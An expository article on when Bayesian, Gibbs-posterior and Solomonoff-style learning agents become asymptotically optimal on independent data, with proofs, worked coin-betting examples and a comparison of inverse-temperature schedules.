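# Asymptotic Optimality of Bayesian and Solomonoff-Style Agents in I.I.D. Environments

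## Policies, priors and independent data

A learning agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its behaviour approaches the best achievable value as its data accumulate. Statisticians and AI theorists study this property in agents that start with a prior, a set of weights over models of the world or ways of behaving. Such an agent multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with fit to the data, then acts on the reweighted set, called the posterior. In a Bayesian agent, the factor is the probability that each model gives to the data. A Solomonoff-style agent, following Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, bases its prior on the length of computer programs, giving simpler models more weight.

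In the simplest environment for such an agent, the outcomes X_1, X_2, ... are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution P, which the agent does not know. For example, a forecaster might bet every day on a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Each morning she divides one unit of money between heads and tails, and each evening she keeps the amount she placed on the side that came up.

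A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For the forecaster it is a single number s, the share she puts on heads. (If each morning also brought a clue about the coin, a policy would be a function from clues to shares, and there would be far more policies to choose from.) The utility u(π, X) is what policy π earns on outcome X, always between 0 and 1: here s on heads and 1 − s on tails. The value U(π) is the expected utility under P, which for the forecaster is

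U(s) = 0.6·s + 0.4·(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2·s.

The optimal value U* is the supremum of U(π) over the policies in the class. In the example U* = 0.6, which she reaches by staking everything on heads. If the rules forbade staking the whole unit on one side, U* would still be 0.6, but no policy would attain it. For any ε > 0, the near-optimal set B_ε contains the policies whose value is within ε of U*. In the example these are the shares s ≥ 1 − 5ε. Under a uniform prior over the shares from 0 to 1, B_ε has weight 5ε, or 0.05 when ε = 0.01.

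The forecaster cannot compute U(s) because she does not know the 0.6, but she can compute the average score Û_n(π), the mean utility of π on the first n outcomes. The average score of any one policy tends to its value by the law of large numbers. In a large class, however, some poor policies will score well by luck, and most of the theory deals with this problem.

She can also score policies she never tried, because the result of each toss shows what every division of the money would have earned. This is the full-information setting. A gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he just played has partial feedback, which changes the results considerably. Her bets also have no effect on later tosses, whereas in general reinforcement learning environments an action can alter everything that follows.

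### Two agents

The term "posterior-weighted agent" covers two designs, which differ in what carries the weights.

The Bayes agent assigns a weight to each model, multiplies it by the likelihood of the data under that model, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the weighted mixture. Suppose the forecaster considers two models of the coin, with heads probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and gives each a weight of one half. The mixture probability of heads is then 0.45, so before any data she bets on tails. Ten tosses then give six heads. The likelihoods are 0.6⁶·0.4⁴ ≈ 0.00119 and 0.3⁶·0.7⁴ ≈ 0.00018, so the weight of the 0.6 model rises to 0.87 and the mixture probability of heads rises to 0.56. She now stakes everything on heads, and her value is exactly U*, even though the wrong model still has a weight of 0.13.

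The Gibbs agent has no model of the coin. It puts its weights directly on policies, in proportion to

w(π)·exp(β_n·Û_n(π)),

where w(π) is the prior weight of the policy and β_n is a number called the inverse temperature. These weights are the Gibbs posterior. The agent draws a policy from them and follows it, so its expected value is the posterior value V_n, the average of U(π) under the Gibbs posterior. Take only the policies "all on heads" and "all on tails", with equal prior weights, and the same ten tosses. With β_n = 10 the weights stand as e⁶ to e⁴, heads gets 0.88 of the total, and V_n = 0.4 + 0.2·0.88 ≈ 0.576. The Gibbs agent falls a little short of U* because it still backs tails about one time in eight.

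Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, describe the difference as one between a likelihood and a loss function. A likelihood has to specify the process that generates the data fully enough to simulate new data, while a loss function only has to measure how well a candidate fits a data point. They also report that computer scientists often treat the resulting weights, the Gibbs posterior, as a "randomized estimator" that produces good candidates at random, whereas Martin and Syring use them to express uncertainty about the best candidate. The agent described above follows the computer scientists' reading. Ortega (2024) also adopts it in *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, where the optimal policy is a distribution and acting optimally means sampling from it.

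The two designs share a common case. *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* (2020) shows that Bayes' rule is a Gibbs posterior with a particular score. Let the candidates be models θ, let the score of a model on an outcome be log p_θ(X), and set β_n = n. Then

exp(n·(1/n)·Σ log p_θ(X_i)) = Π p_θ(X_i),

which is the likelihood. The weights then agree, but the Bayes agent goes on to average the models and choose one best action, where the Gibbs agent draws at random. The logarithmic score can also be arbitrarily far below zero, so theorems for utilities between 0 and 1 do not carry over to it without extra conditions.

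The exponential form may look arbitrary, but it solves an optimization problem. Among all distributions Q over policies, the Gibbs posterior maximizes

(average of Û_n under Q) − (1/β_n)·KL(Q, w),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior w. To check this, write G for the Gibbs posterior and Z for its normalizing constant, the prior average of exp(β_n·Û_n). By definition log(dG/dw) = β_n·Û_n − log Z. Averaging log(dQ/dG) under Q therefore gives

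KL(Q, G) = KL(Q, w) − β_n·(average of Û_n under Q) + log Z.

Dividing by β_n and rearranging shows that the objective equals (1/β_n)·(log Z − KL(Q, G)). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the objective is largest at Q = G. A larger inverse temperature β_n means a smaller penalty for departing from the prior.

### The inverse temperature and its notations

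The name comes from statistical physics, as Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil explain in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025). At β_n = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as β_n grows with the data held fixed, it concentrates on the highest-scoring policies. Maurer and colleagues also prove that the average loss on the data never rises as β_n grows. In terms of scores, the first derivative of log Z with respect to β_n is the posterior average of Û_n, and the second is its posterior variance, which cannot be negative. Raising the inverse temperature β_n therefore never lowers the agent's average score on past data, but it can still lower the value if the highest-scoring policies scored well by luck.

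Throughout, β_n multiplies the average score Û_n. Since n·Û_n is the total score, the linear schedule β_n = λn gives weights proportional to w(π)·exp(λ·Σu(π, X_i)). Each observation then counts with the same strength λ, the learning rate, regardless of sample size. If β_n grows more slowly than n, each observation counts for less as the sample grows.

Authors write the same quantity in several ways. Statisticians usually work with losses, which gives the same normalized weights. If the loss is 1 − u, the average loss is 1 − Û_n, and exp(−β_n·(1 − Û_n)) differs from exp(β_n·Û_n) only by a constant factor that cancels in normalization. The position of n matters more. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, write a separate factor n in the exponent, so their learning rate ω_n is β_n/n. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior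 Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, also writes n separately but calls the per-observation strength β_t. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses λ for the whole inverse temperature, which is easy to confuse with the learning rate.

| Work | Exponent | Equals β_n |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | −β × average loss | β |
| *Practical calibration of the temperature parameter in Gibbs posteriors* | −α × average loss | α |
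| *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* | −λ × average loss | λ |
| Syring and Martin | −ω_n × n × average loss | n·ω_n |
| Martin and Syring | −η × n × average loss | n·η |
| Mildner | −t × β_t × loss L_t, at sample size t | t·β_t, written s_t |

### The universal prior

For an agent that should be able to learn anything a computer could express, the usual choice is a universal prior over policies. It gives each policy a weight of about 2 to the minus K, where K is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. "Bet everything on heads" has a short program, so its weight is relatively large. A policy that contains a thousand patternless binary digits needs a program of about a thousand bits, so its weight is tiny but still positive.

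The weights have a finite sum if no valid program is a prefix of another. If the computer reads random bits from a fair coin, the chance that it reads a given program of length K is 2^−K. No two programs can come up on the same run, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the sum can be less than 1, in which case one either rescales the weights or works with the deficit. Solomonoff originally defined the prior probability of a string as the chance that the computer's output begins with that string when its input is random bits. Leike cites a result by Wood and colleagues that this prior is equivalent to the one built from the weights. Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant number of bits, c, so it changes any weight by at most a factor of 2^c.

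No program can compute these weights exactly, because no program can compute K. Suppose a program could. Then for any number m, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds m. (Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have m bits or fewer.) This program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of m, so for large m it is much shorter than m bits. But no program of m bits or fewer can print a string whose complexity exceeds m, which is a contradiction.

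One can approximate K by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has produced the object so far. This length falls to K after a finite time, but one can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Leike therefore treats Solomonoff's construction as a gold standard for learning rather than an algorithm. His analysis also assumes that the class of models contains the true distribution, which is called the realizable case.

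### What it means to converge

An agent with a Gibbs posterior is asymptotically optimal if V_n → U*. For the Bayes agent, the value of its chosen action replaces V_n. Both quantities depend on the tosses, so they are random and can converge in more than one sense. The shortfall D_n = U* − V_n lies between 0 and 1.

- Convergence in mean: the expected shortfall E[D_n] tends to 0.
- Convergence in probability: for every ε > 0, the probability that D_n exceeds ε tends to 0.
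- Almost sure convergence: with probability one over the whole infinite data sequence, D_n tends to 0.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent for bounded, nonnegative shortfalls. One direction follows from Markov's inequality, P(D_n > ε) ≤ E[D_n]/ε, and the other from splitting the expectation at ε, which gives E[D_n] ≤ ε + P(D_n > ε).

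Almost sure convergence implies both and is strictly stronger. Suppose an agent puts all its weight on heads, except that on day n it lapses with probability 1/n, independently of other days, and puts all its weight on tails. Its expected shortfall on day n is 0.2/n, which tends to 0. The probability of no lapse from day N + 1 to day M is the product of the factors (n − 1)/n, which telescopes to N/M. This tends to 0 as M grows, so with probability one the agent lapses infinitely often. If the probability of a lapse on day n were 1/n² instead, the chance of any lapse after day N would be at most 1/N, so with probability one the lapses would end.

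An agent with the 1/n lapses would still do well on average, since it can expect only about 14 lapses in the first million days. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) draw this distinction for general environments in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to vanish, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only its running average to vanish, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes if they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

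Statisticians usually state their theorems in terms of where the posterior weight concentrates, which translates directly into bounds on the shortfall D_n. If the Gibbs posterior gives B_ε a weight of at least 1 − δ, then D_n is at most ε + δ. Conversely, every policy outside B_ε falls short by more than ε, so the posterior weight outside B_ε is at most D_n/ε. Hence V_n → U* exactly when the posterior weight of B_ε tends to 1 for every ε > 0, whichever mode of convergence is used for both limits. Syring and Martin prove concentration in mean for i.i.d. data, with rates. Mildner proves almost sure concentration, for dependent data as well, without assuming that any candidate attains the optimum.

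Marcus Hutter and other universal AI researchers ask the same question about agents in general environments, especially AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior. The LessWrong sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that this theory should be the central paradigm of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents.

Asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee because a limit does not depend on what happens in any finite period. A forecaster who backed tails for a billion days and then switched to the side with more past wins would satisfy the definition, despite an expected loss of 200 million units compared with backing heads from the start. Leike criticizes his own results on the same grounds, noting that the agent can be arbitrarily lazy. He would prefer finite-time guarantees, but they are impossible in fully general environments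 without further assumptions.

He still defends the criterion, because the alternatives depend on the prior. Any Bayes agent is optimal according to its own prior, however eccentric that prior is. Asymptotic optimality refers only to the true environment, so it tests whether the influence of the prior eventually disappears. The two-policy Gibbs agent is an example of an agent that passes. If its prior favours tails by a million to one, roughly the penalty a universal prior gives a program for 20 extra bits, and λ = 1, the log-odds for heads start at −13.8, rise by one with each head and fall by one with each tail. They rise by 0.2 a day on average, so the expected log-odds reach zero after about 69 days and keep rising without limit. With λ = 0.1, the same recovery takes about 690 days. If the prior weight of heads were exactly zero, the agent would never recover, however much data it saw.

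## Learning the true distribution by Bayes' rule

The Bayes agent is asymptotically optimal if its class contains at most countably many models and its prior gives any positive weight to the true distribution P. The posterior weight of P then tends to 1 almost surely, and the value of the agent's actions tends to U*.

Each model Q in the class is a distribution over single outcomes, and the agent treats the outcomes as independent draws from it. Q therefore gives the first n outcomes, written x_1:n, the probability Q(x_1:n) = Q(x_1)·...·Q(x_n). The agent's own probability for them is the mixture

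ξ(x_1:n) = Σ w(Q)·Q(x_1:n),

and Bayes' rule gives P the posterior weight w_n(P) = w(P)·P(x_1:n)/ξ(x_1:n).

### Concentration on the true model

Against a single rival Q, the law of large numbers settles the matter. The logarithm of Q(x_1:n)/P(x_1:n) is a sum of n independent terms with mean −KL(P, Q), which is negative whenever Q differs from P, so the ratio shrinks roughly like exp(−n·KL(P, Q)). But an infinite class can contain rivals arbitrarily close to P, and at any given time the data may have failed to rule out infinitely many of them. The proof gets round this by treating all the rivals as one. Let

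R(x_1:n) = Σ_{Q≠P} w(Q)·Q(x_1:n)/(1 − w(P)) and L_n = R(x_1:n)/P(x_1:n).

The posterior odds against P are L_n times the prior odds against P, so w_n(P) → 1 exactly when L_n → 0.

The likelihood ratio L_n is a martingale: like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, its expected next value equals its present value. Given the first n outcomes, the expected next value is

Σ_x P(x)·R(x_1:n x)/(P(x_1:n)·P(x)) = Σ_x R(x_1:n x)/P(x_1:n) = L_n.

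(If some rival allows an outcome that P rules out, the sums skip that outcome and the last equality becomes ≤, but the proof still works.) Leike credits this fact to Joseph Doob, who also proved that a nonnegative process of this kind converges almost surely to a finite limit. We write L_∞ for the limit of our process.

The martingale property alone does not make the limit zero. Leike uses the example of a true coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and a single rival hypothesis that gives heads probability 1/3. Each head halves L_n and each tail doubles it, so the expected next value is (2/3)·(1/2) + (1/3)·2 = 1 times the current one. The mean of L_n is therefore always 1, but a typical value after n tosses is about 2^(−n/3). Increasingly rare sequences with a surplus of tails keep the mean at 1.

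What forces the limit to zero is that distinct i.i.d. sources are mutually singular: some set of infinite sequences has probability one under the first source and zero under the second. Let F be the set of sequences in which every outcome x has long-run frequency P(x). By the law of large numbers, P gives F probability one. Any rival Q differs from P on some outcome, and under Q the frequency of that outcome tends to the wrong number, so Q gives F probability zero. The same F works against every rival, and a countable sum of zeros is zero, so R(F) = 0 as well. (For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities, and F uses the frequencies of a countable family of events that determines the distribution.)

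To carry this over to L_∞, let A be any event determined by the first m outcomes, and let 1_A be 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. For n ≥ m, the factor P cancels in the expectation, which gives E[L_n·1_A] ≤ R(A). Fatou's lemma, which bounds the expectation of a limit by the limit of the expectations, then gives E[L_∞·1_A] ≤ R(A). Both sides are finite measures as functions of A, so the inequality extends to every event in the σ-algebra generated by such events, including F. This gives E[L_∞·1_F] ≤ R(F) = 0. Since F has probability one under P, L_∞ = 0 and w_n(P) → 1 almost surely.

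The martingale property also limits the chance that the data will badly mislead the agent. By Ville's inequality, the probability that L_n ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. For example, the odds against the truth have at most a 1% chance of ever rising to 100 times their starting value.

### From beliefs to value

After n outcomes the agent predicts the next one with the distribution m_n(x) = Σ w_n(Q)·Q(x) and takes the action a with the highest expected utility under m_n. The total variation distance TV(P, m_n) is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and under m_n. If utility lies between 0 and 1, switching from P to m_n changes its expectation by at most TV(P, m_n). This is because the expectation is the integral, over levels c from 0 to 1, of the probability that the utility exceeds c, and the switch changes each of those probabilities by at most TV(P, m_n).

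Write U_m for expected utility under m_n. For every policy π,

U(π) − U(a) = [U(π) − U_m(π)] + [U_m(π) − U_m(a)] + [U_m(a) − U(a)].

The outer brackets are each at most TV(P, m_n), and the middle one is at most zero because a is the best action under m_n. Taking the supremum over π gives

U* − U(a) ≤ 2·TV(P, m_n).

Since m_n gives P the weight w_n(P), only the remaining weight can make m_n differ from P, so TV(P, m_n) ≤ 1 − w_n(P). The shortfall is therefore at most 2·(1 − w_n(P)), which tends to 0 almost surely.

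The factor 2 is the best possible. When the coin has bias p and the mixture's probability is exactly 1/2, a forecaster who breaks the tie the wrong way loses |2p − 1|, which is twice the distance |p − 1/2|. In most cases, however, the value converges long before the posterior does. The forecaster needs about 42 million tosses for each nat of evidence (the unit of information based on the natural logarithm) to tell a coin of bias 0.7 from one of bias 0.7001, but the best bet is the same for both.

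### A true model at long odds

Suppose the true coin has bias 0.7 and a prior weight of 2^−50, while a fair coin has a weight of 1/2. We can compare these two without regard to any other models. Each head multiplies the odds on the true coin by 1.4 and each tail multiplies them by 0.6, so the evidence gains on average

0.7·ln 1.4 + 0.3·ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0823 nats per toss.

The log-odds start at −49·ln 2 ≈ −34.0, so they reach zero after about 413 tosses. The gain per toss has a standard deviation of 0.39 nats, so the crossing typically comes about 100 tosses earlier or later. Another 56 tosses raise the odds to about 99 to 1.

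If these are her only two models, the forecaster loses nothing from the small prior, because any blend of 0.5 and 0.7 is above 1/2 and she bets on heads from the first morning. The prior matters if she can take a sure payment of 0.6 each morning instead of betting. She then takes the payment until her probability of heads passes 0.6, which happens when the two models become equally probable. This takes about 413 mornings, and she gives up 0.1 units on each, or about 41 units in total. Each additional bit of complexity in the true model would add about 8 mornings.

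### Merging of opinions

The mixture's probabilities also converge to P's for events beyond the next outcome. Given the first n outcomes, the agent's distribution over the whole infinite future is again w_n(P) times the true distribution plus a remainder, so the two distributions differ by at most 1 − w_n(P) on any event, including events about long-run frequencies.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general theorem in 1962. As Leike states it, the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions over the whole future tends to 0 almost surely if every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under P. This condition, absolute continuity, follows from dominance,

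ξ(x_1:n) ≥ w(P)·P(x_1:n),

which holds because the other terms of the mixture are never negative. The theorem does not require independent data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go through the same steps, from positive prior weight to dominance to merging, for an agent that predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling its environment.

Merging matters when the class includes sources that are not i.i.d., because the posterior may then never concentrate on the true source. Leike describes a source that gives heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and then behaves like a fair coin. If the true coin is fair and k heads come before the first tail, the likelihood ratio of this source to the truth stays at (4/3)^k·(2/3) from then on. More data therefore cannot rule the source out, but its predictions after the first tail are identical to the fair coin's. Sunehag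 and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use the general result that, with probability one, either another source's likelihood ratio to the truth tends to zero or its predictions merge with the true ones.

Doob proved another theorem about Bayesian learning in 1949, which covers both countable and uncountable classes. Suppose the true parameter is drawn from the agent's own prior, and the data are then drawn i.i.d. from the corresponding distribution. Under very general conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter with probability one. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) relates this theorem to the mutual singularity of distributions over infinite sequences, which the proof above also used.

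Doob's theorem guarantees consistency for every parameter outside some set of prior probability zero. In a countable class with positive weights, no model is in such a set, so the theorem includes the result above. In a continuous class, the set can contain the true parameter, as in the example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) of a prior that puts all its weight on a single wrong value. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) acknowledges this limitation but recommends the theorem as an easy way to establish consistency almost everywhere.

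### Solomonoff's error bound

None of these limits comes with a rate, but dominance supplies one. Taking logarithms and expectations gives a bound on the total relative entropy,

KL_n = E[ln(P(x_1:n)/ξ(x_1:n))] ≤ ln(1/w(P)).

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so KL_n is also the sum, over the first n outcomes, of the expected divergence of each prediction from P. The squared distance between two distributions is never more than their divergence. Hence, with the universal weight w(P) = 2^−K(P),

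Σ_t E[Σ_x (P(x) − m_{t−1}(x))²] ≤ KL_n ≤ K(P)·ln 2.

Solomonoff proved this for binary sequences in 1978, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends it to any finite set of outcomes. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the total error over an infinite future is finite. For a coin with K(P) = 50, the total is at most 34.7. Heads and tails contribute equally to this total, so the expected number of tosses on which the forecaster's probability of heads is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 34.7/(2·0.01), or about 1,730.

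When the models are distinct i.i.d. sources, the bound on KL_n is exact in the limit. Since P(x_1:n)/ξ(x_1:n) = w_n(P)/w(P),

KL_n = ln(1/w(P)) − E[ln(1/w_n(P))].

The last term tends to 0 because the posterior concentrates on P and ln(1/w_n(P)) is uniformly integrable. The uniform integrability holds because the mean of 1/w_n(P) never exceeds 1/w(P). The 413 tosses in the earlier example follow from the same bound, ln(1/w(P)), on total expected divergence. If the class contains only the two coins and we rescale their weights to sum to one, the true coin has a weight of about 2^−49. The bound is then 49·ln 2 ≈ 34.0 nats. An agent that predicts like a fair coin accumulates 0.0823 nats per toss, so it reaches the bound after about 413 tosses.

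For actions with general losses between 0 and 1, let L_n(ξ) be the total expected loss of the agent that acts on the mixture, and L_n(P) that of an agent that knows P. (They are unrelated to the likelihood ratio L_n.) The bound that Hutter states, with D_n as his symbol for KL_n, is

0 ≤ L_n(ξ) − L_n(P) ≤ KL_n + √(4·L_n(P)·KL_n + KL_n²) ≤ 2·KL_n + 2·√(L_n(P)·KL_n).

If the informed agent's total loss is finite, so is the excess. Otherwise the excess grows at most like √n, so the excess per step tends to zero. For the 0.7 coin, if K(P) = 50 and the loss on each toss is 1 minus the forecaster's earnings, the informed agent loses 3,000 units in 10,000 tosses, and the middle expression limits the excess to about 680 units.

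Total squared error is smaller than KL_n but can't replace it in the bound. Hutter shows this with a mixture of two equally weighted models. Under the true model, the event 1 never happens, while the other model gives it a probability of 2c. Ignoring the event leads to a loss of 1 if it happens, and taking a needless precaution leads to a loss of c. The mixture gives the event a probability of c, so the agent takes the precaution and incurs a loss of c. The squared error on that step is only 2c², so the bound would become 4c². For c = 0.01, it would allow an excess loss of only 0.0004, but the actual excess is 0.01.

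The bound is much better than √n when one action is clearly better than the other. Leike proves that if the probability of heads stays at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of excess wrong guesses is at most KL_n/ε. To see why in the i.i.d. case, let g ≥ ε be the distance from 1/2. The agent guesses the wrong side only if its prediction is on the other side of 1/2, which makes the divergence at that toss at least 2g². The wrong guess adds 2g to the expected excess, which is at most the divergence divided by g. For the 0.7 coin, this limits the expected excess to 34.7/0.2 ≈ 173 wrong guesses, however long she plays.

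Finite total error doesn't give a computable rate for individual steps when the class includes every computable source. Suppose the true coin has two heads. The source "heads until toss one billion, then tails" has a short program, so it keeps a comparatively large weight until that toss. Similar programs exist for later tosses whose numbers have short descriptions. According to Leike, the mixture's probability of the correct outcome here tends to 1 more slowly than any computable function. The agent can still make at most K(P) wrong guesses, because each wrong guess at least halves ξ(x_1:n), which by dominance never falls below 2^−K(P).

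### A coin with an incomputable bias

There are countably many programs but uncountably many biases, so nearly all biases are incomputable. One example is the number whose first decimal is 7 and whose (n+1)-th decimal is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. No program computes such a bias θ, so a coin with that bias has no prior weight of its own, and the bound K(P)·ln 2 doesn't apply.

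But the class of all computable sources contains a substitute. Let ρ be the uniform mixture over all biases from 0 to 1. It gives a string with h heads in n tosses the probability

ρ(x_1:n) = ∫ q^h·(1 − q)^(n−h) dq = h!·(n − h)!/(n + 1)!,

which a short program can compute. This source is not i.i.d.: after h heads in n tosses it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. Dividing the true probability by ρ gives

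P(x_1:n)/ρ(x_1:n) = (n + 1)·[n!/(h!·(n − h)!)]·θ^h·(1 − θ)^(n−h),

which is n + 1 times the binomial probability of h heads. By Stirling's formula, no binomial probability exceeds about 1/√(2πn·θ(1 − θ)). The universal mixture dominates ρ with weight 2^−K(ρ), so

KL_n ≤ K(ρ)·ln 2 + ½·ln n − ½·ln(2πθ(1 − θ)) + o(1),

where o(1) is a term that tends to 0. Hutter gives a general version for smooth families with d parameters, where the total grows like (d/2)·ln n. He explains the logarithm by the precision that the data allow. After n tosses, nobody can tell θ from another number within about 1/√n of it. One such number has about ½·log₂ n binary digits, and those digits cost ½·ln n nats.

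The shortfall on each toss is at most twice the total variation distance, and therefore at most √(2d) by Pinsker's inequality, where d is the divergence at that toss. By Jensen's inequality, the average expected shortfall over n tosses is at most √(2·KL_n/n). The table compares a computable bias near 0.7 with an incomputable one, taking K(P) = 50 for the first and K(ρ) = 50 for the second.

| Tosses | KL_n at most, computable | Average shortfall at most | KL_n at most, incomputable | Average shortfall at most |
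|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.7 | 0.263 | 38.0 | 0.276 |
| 1 million | 34.7 | 0.0083 | 41.4 | 0.0091 |
| 1 billion | 34.7 | 0.00026 | 44.9 | 0.00030 |

If an agent's models are only the coins with computable biases, its predictions converge toss by toss as well as on average, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1. Convergence on average alone would still allow occasional bad tosses. Let f_n be the fraction of heads so far. The log-likelihood of a coin with bias q is n·(f_n·ln q + (1 − f_n)·ln(1 − q)), which rises until q = f_n and then falls. Fix ε > 0 and choose a rational bias q_0 so close to θ that its expected log-likelihood per toss exceeds those of θ − ε and θ + ε by at least some δ > 0. Since f_n → θ almost surely, every coin more than ε away from θ eventually has a log-likelihood at least nδ/2 below that of q_0. The total posterior weight of all those coins is then at most exp(−nδ/2)/w(q_0),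 which tends to 0. The prediction therefore tends to θ and the shortfall to 0, although the posterior never settles on any single model.

Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, also claims that Solomonoff's model performs well when the environment is not computable. Dominance supports this claim for coins with incomputable biases, because the universal mixture loses at most a constant number of nats relative to any computable prior over biases, not just the uniform one.

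A positive weight on particular biases is still useful. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) compares two priors on a run of n heads. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a tail on the next toss is 1/(n + 2). If half the prior weight goes to the two-headed coin and half stays uniform, the probability falls to 1/(n + 2)². After 98 heads, that is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The hypothesis that all tosses land heads can be confirmed only under the second prior, since the uniform prior gives it a weight of zero.

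The same difficulty prevents full merging for most coins. If a coin has bias θ, the long-run frequency of heads is exactly θ with true probability one. If ξ gives this event probability zero, its conditional probability under ξ remains zero whatever the data, so the two distributions over the infinite future stay at the maximum distance of 1. These events are disjoint for different θ, so ξ can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. For all other biases, the agent can learn the probability of heads on the next toss to any desired accuracy, but it remains certain that the limiting frequency is not θ.

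## How fast the inverse temperature may grow

For the Bayes agent, the likelihood fixes how strongly each outcome counts. The Gibbs agent uses only scores, so its designer has to choose the inverse temperature β_n for each sample size. Poor policies keep too much weight if β_n stays too small, and the weight can go to poor policies that happened to score well if β_n grows too fast. The table gives the results for an agent with full information, assuming that the near-optimal set B_ε has positive prior weight for every ε > 0 and that some poor policies also have prior weight. Pure maximization, the limiting case β_n = ∞, means following a policy with the highest average score.

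| Schedule | Finite class | Infinite class |
|---|---|---|
| β_n bounded | V_n stays below U* | V_n stays below U* |
| β_n → ∞ and β_n/n → 0 | V_n → U* | V_n → U* |
| β_n = λn | V_n → U* | limiting shortfall at most λ/8, sometimes positive |
| Pure maximization | V_n → U* | can fail completely |

### Bounded inverse temperatures

If two policies have values 0.6 and 0.5, equal prior weights, and β_n = 10 at every sample size, their average scores tend to their values, so their weights tend to the ratio e⁶ to e⁵. The better policy's share tends to e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731, and V_n tends to 0.5 + 0.1·0.731 ≈ 0.573. More data make the two scores more accurate but do not raise this limit. A constant inverse temperature of 46 would bring the limit within 0.001 of U*, but no finite constant would make it equal U*.

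The same thing happens in any class. If β_n never exceeds B, the factor exp(β_n·Û_n) lies between 1 and e^B, so every set of policies keeps at least a fraction e^−B of its prior weight. If the policies that fall short by ε or more have prior weight p, the shortfall is always at least ε·p·e^−B.

With a universal prior the loss can be much larger. At β_n = 10, an advantage of 0.1 in value multiplies a policy's relative weight by e, which offsets only 1.4 bits of extra program length. If the better policy's program is 20 bits longer than the other policy's, the better policy's final share of the weight is about 0.000003, however much data the agent sees.

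### Finitely many policies

In a finite class, any schedule with β_n → ∞ works, and so does pure maximization. Let Δ_n be the largest difference |Û_n(π) − U(π)| over the class. By the law of large numbers, each difference tends to 0 almost surely, so Δ_n does too because the class is finite.

The top scorer scores at least as well as an optimal policy, which scores at least U* − Δ_n. Its value is therefore at least U* − 2Δ_n, which settles the case of pure maximization. For the Gibbs agent, let π* be an optimal policy. Every policy outside B_ε scores less than U* − ε + Δ_n, so once Δ_n ≤ ε/4, each of them trails π* by at least ε/2. Their total posterior weight is then at most

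exp(−β_n·ε/2)/w(π*),

which tends to 0 if β_n → ∞.

However slow the growth, the limit is the same, but the agent may take a very long time to get near it. With β_n = ln n and the two policies above, the odds on the better policy grow only like n^0.1. After a million outcomes they stand at about 4 to 1, and V_n is still only 0.58. (Logarithmic schedules return later, for agents that see only the results of their own choices.)

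The proof uses the finiteness of the class only to show that Δ_n tends to 0, a property known as a uniform law of large numbers. Some infinite classes also have this property, such as the forecaster's shares s. If f_n is the fraction of heads so far, the average score of s differs from its value by |f_n − 0.6|·|2s − 1|, which is at most |f_n − 0.6|. The average scores of all her policies therefore converge to their values together, and every schedule that tends to infinity works for her. Syring and Martin cite a similar result by Victor Chernozhukov and Han Hong, which gives concentration for any learning rate, but warn that a uniform law can be hard to verify in nonparametric problems. The uniform law is false for a class as rich as all computable policies.

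### How much luck is worth

In a rich class, some poor policies will always have excellent scores. The agent can still succeed if these policies have so little prior weight in total that their scores don't make up for it. Hoeffding's moment bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, makes this comparison possible: for every policy π and every β ≥ 0,

E exp(β·(Û_n(π) − U(π))) ≤ exp(β²/8n).

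To prove it, consider a single outcome first and let ψ(t) = ln E exp(t·u(π, X)). Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = U(π). The second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance of the utility after we reweight its distribution by exp(t·u). A quantity between 0 and 1 never lies more than 1/2 from the point 1/2, so its variance is at most 1/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(t) ≤ t·U(π) + t²/8. With t = β/n, independence multiplies n identical factors, and

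E exp(β·Û_n(π)) = exp(n·ψ(β/n)) ≤ exp(β·U(π) + β²/8n).

The right-hand side equals exp(β·(U(π) + β/8n)). So, on average, luck helps a policy no more than adding β/8n to its value would. For n = 10,000, this increase is 0.00125 if β = √n = 100, and 0.125 if β = n.

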